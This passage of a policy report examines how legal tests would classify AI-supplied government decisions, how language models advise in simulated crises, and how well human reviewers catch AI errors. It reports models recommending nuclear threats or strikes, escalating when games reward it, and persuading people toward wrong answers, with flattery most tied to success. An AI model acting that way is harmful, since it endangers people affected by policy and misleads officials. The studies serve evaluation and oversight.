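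A 2026 book by the reporters Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan also says that Trump and Navarro worked out the rates together. According to Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*, Trump had rejected USTR's figures on foreign tariffs a week earlier and told an aide to "Google it". Google now places AI-written summaries above many search results, so an aide could bring a president a model's answer without knowing that AI wrote it. Nobody has established that this happened, but ruling it out would require a record of where each number came from.

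The courts never had to consider who wrote the tariff formula. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs by six votes to three, holding that the emergency law Trump had used does not authorise tariffs at all (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). Trump replaced them with a 10% tariff under another law. The replacement expired in July. James reported that the Court of International Trade had ruled it unlawful in May and that the administration had appealed. In October, the same court certified a class action for refunds of the original tariffs on behalf of more than 330,000 importers, according to Rogelberg.

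### "Principal basis" in the United States

Legal tests of AI's role in a decision were written for hiring, benefits and credit, and none clearly covers a tariff schedule. But applying them to one shows how they would treat a method that a chatbot supplied.

The American test is whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision. Even if a use is listed as presumed high-impact, an agency can avoid the safeguards by documenting that the output is not a principal basis, or that the use falls outside the definition for another reason. The agency must publish a summary of this finding unless a law or government-wide policy prevents it.

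The federal personnel agency, OPM, gives the most detailed guidance on the phrase "principal basis". Its director, Kupor (2026), asks in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* what "in fact supplies the justification" for a decision. If a model summarises job applications, the summary is generally not a principal basis when the official also reads the applications, would reach the same result from them alone, and cites them in the reasons. If officials approve the model's output without that work, that output is a principal basis, even though a human signed the decision.

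Kupor applies the same reasoning to work done long before a decision. When a model drafts the criteria that staff later use to score applicants, he would treat that use as high-impact unless someone independently checks the criteria against the duties of the job and documents the check. This use is level 4 on the scale. It closely resembles the tariff case because a formula also determines results for cases that nobody has yet considered.

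If a chatbot had supplied the tariff formula, its output would be a principal basis for the rates under Kupor's reading, unless officials had justified the formula independently. USTR's document could look like such a justification because it explains each value and cites academic studies. A reviewer would have to read it closely to notice that it uses a finding about retail prices to support a number for import prices. Kupor's test works only if someone checks whether the stated reasons are good, as well as whether they exist.

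The guidance also gives agencies an incentive to claim the independent review and skip it. Kupor opens by warning agencies that they may be losing efficiency by not using AI, but an official who reads every application in full saves little time. The appendix includes model wording for a finding that a use is not high-impact. That wording commits an agency to reconsider the finding if tests or audits show that the review isn't working, but agencies don't have to adopt it. The guidance covers only hiring, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

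### Preparatory tasks and strong reliance in Europe

The EU AI Act exempts a system from the high-risk rules, even if its purpose is on the high-risk list, when it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it does any one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
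- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A developer that relies on it must document why.

The Act's introductory text lists indexing, searching, linking data and translating initial documents among its examples of preparatory tasks. Most of these are harmless, and requiring a full risk assessment for each would be wasteful. But "preparatory" describes when a task happens, and early work can determine the outcome. If a search tool misses one document, an asylum seeker could lose their case before an officer starts to assess it.

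If a chatbot proposed a tariff formula before officials assessed anything, a ministry could call the task preparatory. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exemption, since the formula determined every rate above the minimum. A court that considered the chatbot's influence would reject that reading, but a busy compliance officer who looked only at the list might accept it.

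A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a low score for her. European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. In a December 2023 ruling, the EU Court of Justice did not treat this order of events as decisive.

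The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

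The ruling covers personal data, so it doesn't protect a country facing a tariff. Its reasoning would still fit a chatbot's formula well, because the president would have drawn on the formula for nearly every rate and his officials could not have explained how the model produced it. The ruling is less helpful for a single decision, because "strongly" has no numerical definition and the evidence in SCHUFA's case came from a pattern across many loans.

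| Legal wording | What it asks | If a chatbot supplied the tariff formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Principal basis" (US) | What supplied the justification? | Covered, unless officials justified it independently | The agency judges its own use |
| "Preparatory task" (EU AI Act) | Did AI only prepare for an assessment? | Exempt by timing, but not by influence | Early work can settle the result |
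| "Draws strongly" (SCHUFA) | How far did the decision-maker rely on the output? | Covered by analogy | Hard to prove for a single decision |

### Writing regulations at the Transportation Department

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation, whose rules cover the safety of aircraft and gas pipelines, planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

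The department described human control at a demonstration in December 2025. Employees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and that staff would do the rest, including catching false statements. One concluded that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment, so its formal procedures may be stricter than the presenter's description. Two senior technology officials in the administration suspected that the department's talk of leading the government was partly marketing.

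The case for the plan is that rules can take years to write, and the delay leaves dangerous or outdated rules in force. Much of a regulatory document is also repetitive. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that trying the tools made sense, but with "a lot of skepticism".

American courts judge a regulation by the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule, and those reasons are in the preamble, the explanation that comes before the legal text. The presenter was therefore seriously mistaken to describe most of a preamble as "word salad". If Gemini writes the reasons and staff only proofread them, the AI supplies the justification, which is Kupor's sign of a principal basis. A safety regulation has binding effects on human health and safety, so using Gemini this way for one would be high-impact, even though rule-writing is not on the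 list of uses that agencies must presume are high-impact.

Whether proofreading could become real review depends on the staff's expertise. An expert on pipeline valves can tell that a draft has omitted a failure she investigated ten years ago, which a proofreader checking only whether the sentences are correct would miss. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a legal essay, describes the same tension across the government, which is cutting its workforce while trying to rewrite far more rules.

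### Three practical criteria

Officials need a way to judge in an afternoon whether drafting has become decision-making. Three questions would help, and the table applies them to four cases.

| Case | Would the decision have differed without the AI? | Could the official defend it without the AI text? | Did officials form a view first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff formula, if a chatbot supplied it | Perhaps not | Not the value of 0.25 | On tariffs, yes; on the method, unclear |
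| Loan refused because of a credit score | Often | No | Probably not |
| Safety rule drafted by Gemini | Probably, in its details | Only with expert staff | On the aim, but perhaps not the details |
| Translation of the gallium decree | Yes, if it reveals a new fact | Yes, from the decree | No |

**Would the decision have differed without the AI?** The answer to this question comes closest to measuring the AI's influence, and an agency can find it by experiment for decisions it makes often. An agency with 10,000 permit applications could have officials decide a random 1,000 of them without AI. If they refuse 7% of those and 12% of the rest, the AI is almost certainly increasing refusals. With only 1,000 applications and 100 decided without AI, the same gap could easily be chance. The experiment is impossible for a single tariff decision, so officials can only guess whether the AI changed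 it.

The question also leads to misleading answers. Navarro might have proposed the same formula without a chatbot, in which case the AI would have made no difference and the error would have gone through anyway. A good translation of the gallium decree, on the other hand, could change the decision completely by revealing an exemption for existing customers, and that influence would be welcome.

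**Could the official defend the decision without the AI text?** The official would have to explain, without consulting the draft, where the main number came from and why the alternatives were worse. This test would probably have exposed the tariff error, since there is no good reason for choosing 0.25. The decree's translation would pass because anyone can check it against the original, but a lender that can't explain a credit score would fail.

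However, fluent people can defend almost anything. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate moral statements, secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements, and then asked people to explain their ratings. About 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had just recorded. An official may likewise adopt a model's reasoning and sincerely believe it was her own. She also can't explain why the government rejected an option she never saw. Whoever questions her should therefore bring at least one alternative that isn't in the draft.

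One test is whether officials formed a view before anyone opened the AI draft. A dated note written beforehand takes little effort and is easy to audit. It also preserves ideas that people might not recall once they see the AI's suggestions. The AI Act's exemption for improving completed human work rests on a similar idea.

Forming a view before consulting AI offers less protection than it seems to. Fisher's participants had all made a budget before they spoke to a chatbot, and the biased chatbots still influenced them. An official's first view may also come from an AI summary she read that morning. Or it may be too vague to settle the decision, as when a minister wants "a strong response" and leaves the model to choose it. People can also be wrong before they consult AI. If Navarro did propose the tariff formula, he had held his view for years. A rule that rewarded officials for keeping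 to their first view would discourage them from letting AI correct their mistakes.

The questions work better together because they fail on different cases. Before a model drafts anything in the gallium case, two officials could spend half an hour listing the options and the tariff rate they expect. The minister's office could then compare that list with the final brief and ask about every difference. An option that appears only in the AI draft may be the AI's most useful contribution, but staff should be able to support it from sources they have read themselves. If they can't, the office should treat the draft as an AI recommendation and apply the safeguards for level 6, even if the file lists it as drafting support.

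## How language models behave when asked for advice in a crisis

In 2024 researchers began to measure what language models recommend in an international crisis. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, run eight invented countries through a simulated 14-day crisis. All five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had models and national security experts play the same wargame about a clash between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they changed their answers when the scenario changed.

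Later studies using newer models, real countries and far more questions show that models often recommend escalation, that their advice depends on which country they are advising, and that their answers change when someone rewords or repeats a question. This instability is the biggest problem for setting a threshold, because a government that permits a use after testing it assumes that the model will keep behaving as it did in the tests.

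### Questions, games and human comparisons

A foreign ministry that wants to know how a model would advise it after a rival's missile test could describe the test in a paragraph and ask the model to pick one of five responses. A benchmark is a large set of such questions. They cost little to ask, so researchers can vary one detail, such as the country's name, thousands of times and see whether the answers change. But nobody reacts to the model's choice, so a benchmark can't show whether a firm first response would lead to a worse second one.

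In a multi-turn simulation, the model chooses a response, another player reacts, and the crisis develops from there. These simulations can reveal bluffing, escalating retaliation and the effect of a deadline. They are slow, so researchers usually run dozens of games instead of thousands. The scoring rules also partly determine how the players behave.

Neither method shows whether a ministry would get worse advice from a model than from its own staff. To find out, researchers have to give people the same task. The result depends on whom they recruit, since students may choose differently from diplomats. Experts also disagree with one another, so a model's advice isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from theirs.

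### How often models escalate

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) put 66,473 questions to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2 72B. They created the questions by filling different countries' names into 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a country that rejects an old border treaty can either accept the border or rush troops into the disputed area.

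Qwen2 and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, recommended force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude did. On the other three subjects, the differences between models were not statistically significant. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added DeepSeek V3, which fell into the more escalatory group. The choice of model can therefore change the advice a minister gets, even if the office that bought the model compared only price and speed.

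Much of the same team then built a benchmark on nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by adding country names and extra sentences. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

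The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Restraint on one subject did not carry over to others. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers and nuclear use in 1.9%, both more often than any other model. It also refused to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time. A ministry that tested only whether the model avoids conflict would have missed its nuclear recommendations and its refusals on arms control.

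Nuclear use was far more common when models played against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

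In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the rung for tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on a battlefield. Some of these games may have involved only threats, because the ladder ranks a threat of strategic attack above limited nuclear use. Models reached the top rung, all-out nuclear war, three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung, and the game's accident rule, which randomly made some actions more extreme, raised its action to the top. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when losing.

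Payne's scoring rules help to explain these results. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate. The games show that these models had no firm rule against nuclear use when escalation was rewarded, but not how often a model would suggest it to a minister who wanted to avoid a war.

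The models look less unusual when compared with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four training simulations that instructors had written for students at American universities. Each group of students played a government or organisation and chose economic, security and political actions from fixed menus. Six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose from the same menus. Both students and models took more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

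The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second, depending on the model. The comparison is small, with 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second. Part of the drop may have occurred because the students discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt asks the model for both rounds in a single reply.

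The models' explanations sounded milder than their actions. Stability and de-escalation was the most common theme, appearing in roughly a third of cases, even though the models chose harsher measures as the crisis went on. An official who judged the advice by its tone could easily underestimate how harsh it was.

### Advice that depends on the country

In the 2025 benchmark, models gave the United States and Britain more aggressive advice than they gave China and Russia. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, while no model did so for China, India or Russia. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports the same pattern after adding DeepSeek-V3, and that France also received more hawkish advice.

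This may not be bias, because the countries did not always face the same opponents. In the border scenario, for example, the United States confronts Mexico, while China confronts Russia and India confronts Pakistan. Advising restraint towards a neighbour with nuclear weapons is sensible. The researchers got much the same result when they repeated their analysis using only scenarios that all five main countries shared, but the opponents in those scenarios may still not have been equally dangerous.

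The nuclear benchmark produced a different ranking. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest rate among the nine countries.

The two results can both be right. The earlier benchmark measured force of any kind, while the nuclear one counted only nuclear options, and a country with powerful conventional forces has less need for nuclear weapons. Pakistan's actual policy is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The models also drew on information about each country. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias because they can't determine from their study design whether the advice suited the country.

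A ministry can test for this problem fairly easily by asking a model the same question several times with only the country names changed, then having its own experts judge whether the differences between the answers make sense. It should use the names of its real rivals, because an average over nine countries may not apply to the one dispute it cares about.

### Answers that change with wording or repetition

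The nuclear benchmark also measured how consistently each model answered the same prompt. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and the rate varied by model from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear threat or strike.

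The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a fairly high temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Both choices make disagreement more likely. Order probably explains little of the disagreement, though, because models chose each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

In some prompts, the researchers also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. These additions raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not significantly change it for the other five models.

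The options a model is given also affect how escalatory its advice is. In the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory models when the only options were force and no force. When it could also choose a threat of force, it usually chose that instead. An official who asks whether to strike may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who asks for a range of responses.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of the prompt alone could change a model's decision. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons, its rival had none, and launching them guaranteed victory. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each model 30 times in each of four languages, with Alpha losing,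 tied or already winning. The table gives the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching.

| Alpha's position | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Already winning | 40% | 0% |

The other two Claude models also launched less often in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 did too when Alpha was already winning, with its launch rate falling from 53% to 13%. The remaining five models launched in most runs whatever the language.

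Touchent then kept the English prompt for the winning position and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths, which may reflect how Japanese texts discuss nuclear weapons, but the experiment can't establish the cause. A Claude model translated the prompts, so the translations may have contributed to the differences in the table. They can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because both tests used the same English prompt.

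The 93% figure is also alarming because the same model, in the same situation, launched in only 40% of runs when it had no instruction about language. Telling it to think and write in English, which it would have done anyway, more than doubled the rate. A reviewer would have had no reason to expect that instruction to affect a decision about nuclear war.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed just as sharply when games had deadlines. In Payne's games without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four matches against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their storylines may account for some of the change. The other two nuclear studies also tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results.

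| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Nuclear benchmark, escalation questions | Recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |
| Payne's games without a deadline | Reached the rung for tactical nuclear use, or higher, in 17% of games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Reached that rung, or higher, in every game |
| Touchent's final round, all positions and languages | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

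These percentages measure different things, so they can't be averaged into a single risk. A tester might have approved GPT-5.2 as an adviser after running only the benchmark, but would have rejected it after running only Touchent's game.

### Why instability matters most for a threshold

Governments know how to use an adviser with a consistent leaning. A minister who knows that a general always favours force can discount his advice or also ask someone else. She could treat a consistently hawkish model the same way, and her ministry could measure its leaning in advance or buy a different model. Differences between countries are manageable for the same reason, as long as they don't change from day to day.

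Tests are unreliable when a model's answers vary. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to one prompt. A tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing it, and one who asks five times still has a 33% chance. The tester would need to ask 14 times to bring the chance below 5%. Those 14 answers would cover only one wording of the prompt, and an official in a real crisis will type a question that nobody has tested.

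In the expected-harm formula, p, the chance of a serious error, would vary with the deadline in the prompt, the options listed and perhaps the language. A ministry could measure p carefully in quiet conditions and then use the model under a deadline, when p might be several times higher.

Unstable answers also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Two officials could ask the same question and bring the minister opposite recommendations, each apparently backed by the same system. An official who disliked the first answer could keep asking until she got the one she wanted. An investigator who later repeated the official's question might get a different answer and learn nothing about why the official had acted.

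People are inconsistent too, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so we can't tell from their study whether experts would have been more consistent than the models. But an adviser who changes her mind overnight usually remembers her earlier answer and can explain what changed, while a model that starts a new conversation usually has no record of what it said before. A consistent model also isn't necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

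A model's advice must at least be consistent. If its advice on a missile test changes when an official repeats or rewords the question, she should give the recommendation no weight, though the answer may still contain a useful fact or option. A government could require officials to test a model this way before deploying it.

### What users can change

Users can reduce escalation without retraining a model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful starting scenario from Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral 7B. They played ten games for each change they tried and scored every action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera's game to study legal risk and moral harm.

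| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None, with temperature at 1 | 6.37 | – |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to balance goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| An instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

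The model took about six nuclear actions in the ten unmodified games and none in the games with the de-escalation instruction. Even with the best changes, the countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

The changes take almost no effort, so an agency that uses a model for crisis planning should try them. The conclusion about restrictions goes further than the evidence, which comes from one small model and one scenario. The game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, which matters to a ministry because the mildest advice isn't always the best. In Payne's games, when GPT-5.2 was cautious, opponents learned that they could safely pressure it.

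Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which can hide that another answer was almost as likely. It also doesn't stop the answer from changing when the prompt is reworded. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 ran at a temperature of zero in the 2025 benchmark, and their advice still depended heavily on the country.

Telling a model to consider de-escalation is also a policy choice. Whoever writes that instruction into a department's system influences every set of options the model later produces, including those for a crisis in which the minister would have wanted a firm response. A senior official should approve the wording, and the people who read the model's advice should know that it has been given this instruction.

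### Objections to the tests

The most obvious objection is that a model's choices in a game have no real consequences. Touchent presented the decision as a board game partly because some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. Nobody should therefore treat the launch rates in his study or Payne's as forecasts.

The objection is weaker against the nuclear benchmark, where the models had no points to win and still gave inconsistent answers. A model that advises a real minister also has nothing to lose, while a human adviser might lose a career, a city or a family, which may make people more careful than models.

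People also escalate in games, as Solopova's students did. Without human answers to the same questions, nobody can say whether the 23% rate of recommending a nuclear threat or strike is higher or lower than generals' would be. Lamparth's comparison used experts, but its models date from 2024 or earlier. There is therefore little direct evidence that current models are more aggressive than the officials they advise. The stronger reasons for caution are the models' instability and the danger that many offices will rely on the same model and make the same mistake.

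Another complaint about the tests is that they go out of date, and rankings of particular models do so quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models shortly, and they have. No department should choose a supplier from a table published last year. The instability in models' decisions has lasted longer. Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 that rewording or repeating a crisis prompt changed models' decisions, and the nuclear benchmark found the same problem in newer models two years later. When a company updates its model, earlier results may no longer apply, whether good or bad, so a department that had approved the old version would need to test the new one.

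### Trade and sanctions

These studies cover trade much less than force. The 2025 benchmark includes a question on whether a country should join a car trade agreement that would lower prices but might move jobs abroad. Models recommended cooperation to each of the five main countries more than 75% of the time, but that figure covers all international agreements, not just trade. Sanctions appear mainly as one option among several. The benchmark classifies sanctions on foreign leaders as a middle level of intervention, between doing nothing and sending troops.

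Solopova and colleagues ran four simulations, including one on the trade war between the United States and China. Across all four, the economic choices of Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards sanctions and supply-chain measures, while those of the students, ChatGPT and Gemini leaned towards closer alignment with partners. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers inferred it from the most frequent words in the chosen actions.

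*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tested negotiation by having six simulated countries bargain over tariffs and market shares for five simulated years. A program then calculated how much each deal was worth once factories had reached their limits. An agent built on GPT-4o-mini got 75% of its proposals accepted, but its countries scored only 57 out of 100 for economic health. A version that also kept records of how earlier deals had turned out got 85% accepted, and its countries scored 69.

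Kong and colleagues conclude that how often agents reach agreement is a poor guide to the value of their deals. Their results only partly support this, because the agents that reached more agreements also had healthier economies. Still, some deals that sounded successful delivered little, for example because the exporter couldn't produce enough. A trade ministry should check any deal a model proposes for the same weakness. The experiment used a single small model and an invented economy, so its scores don't show how well AI would negotiate for a real country.

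*TradeVerse* (2026) reconstructs real disputes at the World Trade Organization as dialogues between governments. Its tests include identifying which countries supported a complaint. They measure how well a model follows a negotiation, which is useful for summarising cables but is a different skill from recommending a response.

None of these tests shows whether a model would recommend a stockpile, a subsidy, a complaint or a tariff in the gallium case, or whether it would recommend the same thing tomorrow. The trade ministry needs to know both, and could find out in an afternoon by asking the question 20 times, changing the order of the options, lengthening the deadline and substituting another country's name.

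## What human review can catch

Governments usually respond to doubts about a model's reliability by requiring an official to check its output. The expected-harm formula measures the value of this check as d, the share of serious errors that review catches in time. In experiments, d has varied widely depending on who the reviewers were and how they worked.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a model has drafted the options paper on gallium, and an economist in the trade ministry has to review it before it goes to the minister. She needs enough time to read the paper and check some of its sources. She also needs to know the subject, because someone who has never worked on metals can't tell a false figure for refinery costs from a true one. Finally, she needs information that did not come through the model, such as the original cables or a phone call to an importer, because otherwise she can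 only check whether the paper is consistent with itself.

Finding a serious error changes nothing unless the reviewer has the authority to send the paper back. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to the EU data protection supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

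An official must also be able to reject a system's recommendation without endangering her career. The EDPS points out that people may hesitate to override a system because its recommendation could later prove correct. She would then have to explain her decision alone, whereas the blame for following bad advice can be spread across the system and everyone else who used it.

A signature on a finished text may meet none of these conditions. A minister who receives the gallium paper ten minutes before a press conference has time only to correct a typing error or cancel the announcement. Police in Durham, England, had more time when they began using a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS suggests that organisations treat a system as the decision-maker where people rely heavily on its recommendations.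 A government could apply the same rule to policy work and require an office to classify a use of AI as a decision by AI if the reviewer lacks time, knowledge, separate information or a real power to refuse.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept wrong outputs. They can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a correct output in favour of their own worse judgment. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

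*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a national security task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each plane. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers told them the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

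People switched 23% of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 19% for people who were least familiar with AI, 29% for those with moderate familiarity, and 22% for the most familiar. A government that gives a chatbot to all its staff at once will have many people in the middle group.

But the 23% includes people who switched to the right answer, so it is not a rate of automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

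Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials in the easier rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated chance of about 8% of following it, compared with 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5%) as when told it was still being tested (4.6%), which suggests that reviewers can use information about a system's reliability if they get it.

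Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably much too high. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine versions of the experiment gave AI advice, so about 524 trials would have included it. The analysis contains 516 trials, so it seems to count nearly all of these, including those where a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

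*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real military work. Its two experiments put 2,015 Israeli military personnel in front of a detailed replica of an AI targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from human officers than from the system, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying on a single study. The lower approval rate shows that participants were cautious, but they may not have rejected the right strikes.

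Expertise may explain why these military samples did better than the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none had all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, while several of the nine had paid online workers to judge unfamiliar matters they cared little about.

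### Professionals who missed the errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a 2023 experiment in which even very experienced radiologists made the wrong call more than half the time when they were given a wrong suggestion. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

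Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from an AI that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases either way, so their review did nothing to filter out the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers are unlikely to catch errors they haven't been asked to look for, and the European Commission concluded that they need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

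Language models can also persuade people of wrong answers in conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a model. They told some models always to argue for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

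The first of these four experiments tested psychology students, and trade officials know more about tariffs than students know about physics puzzles. But officials also get worse feedback, since a ministry may wait a year to see what a tariff did. An official who has used a model every day during that year may trust it because it writes well and nothing has visibly gone wrong. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

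The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it takes a two-page memo, a ministry should expect few rejections. The ministry could instead let reviewers reject a draft with one sentence and leave the remaining work to the drafting office.

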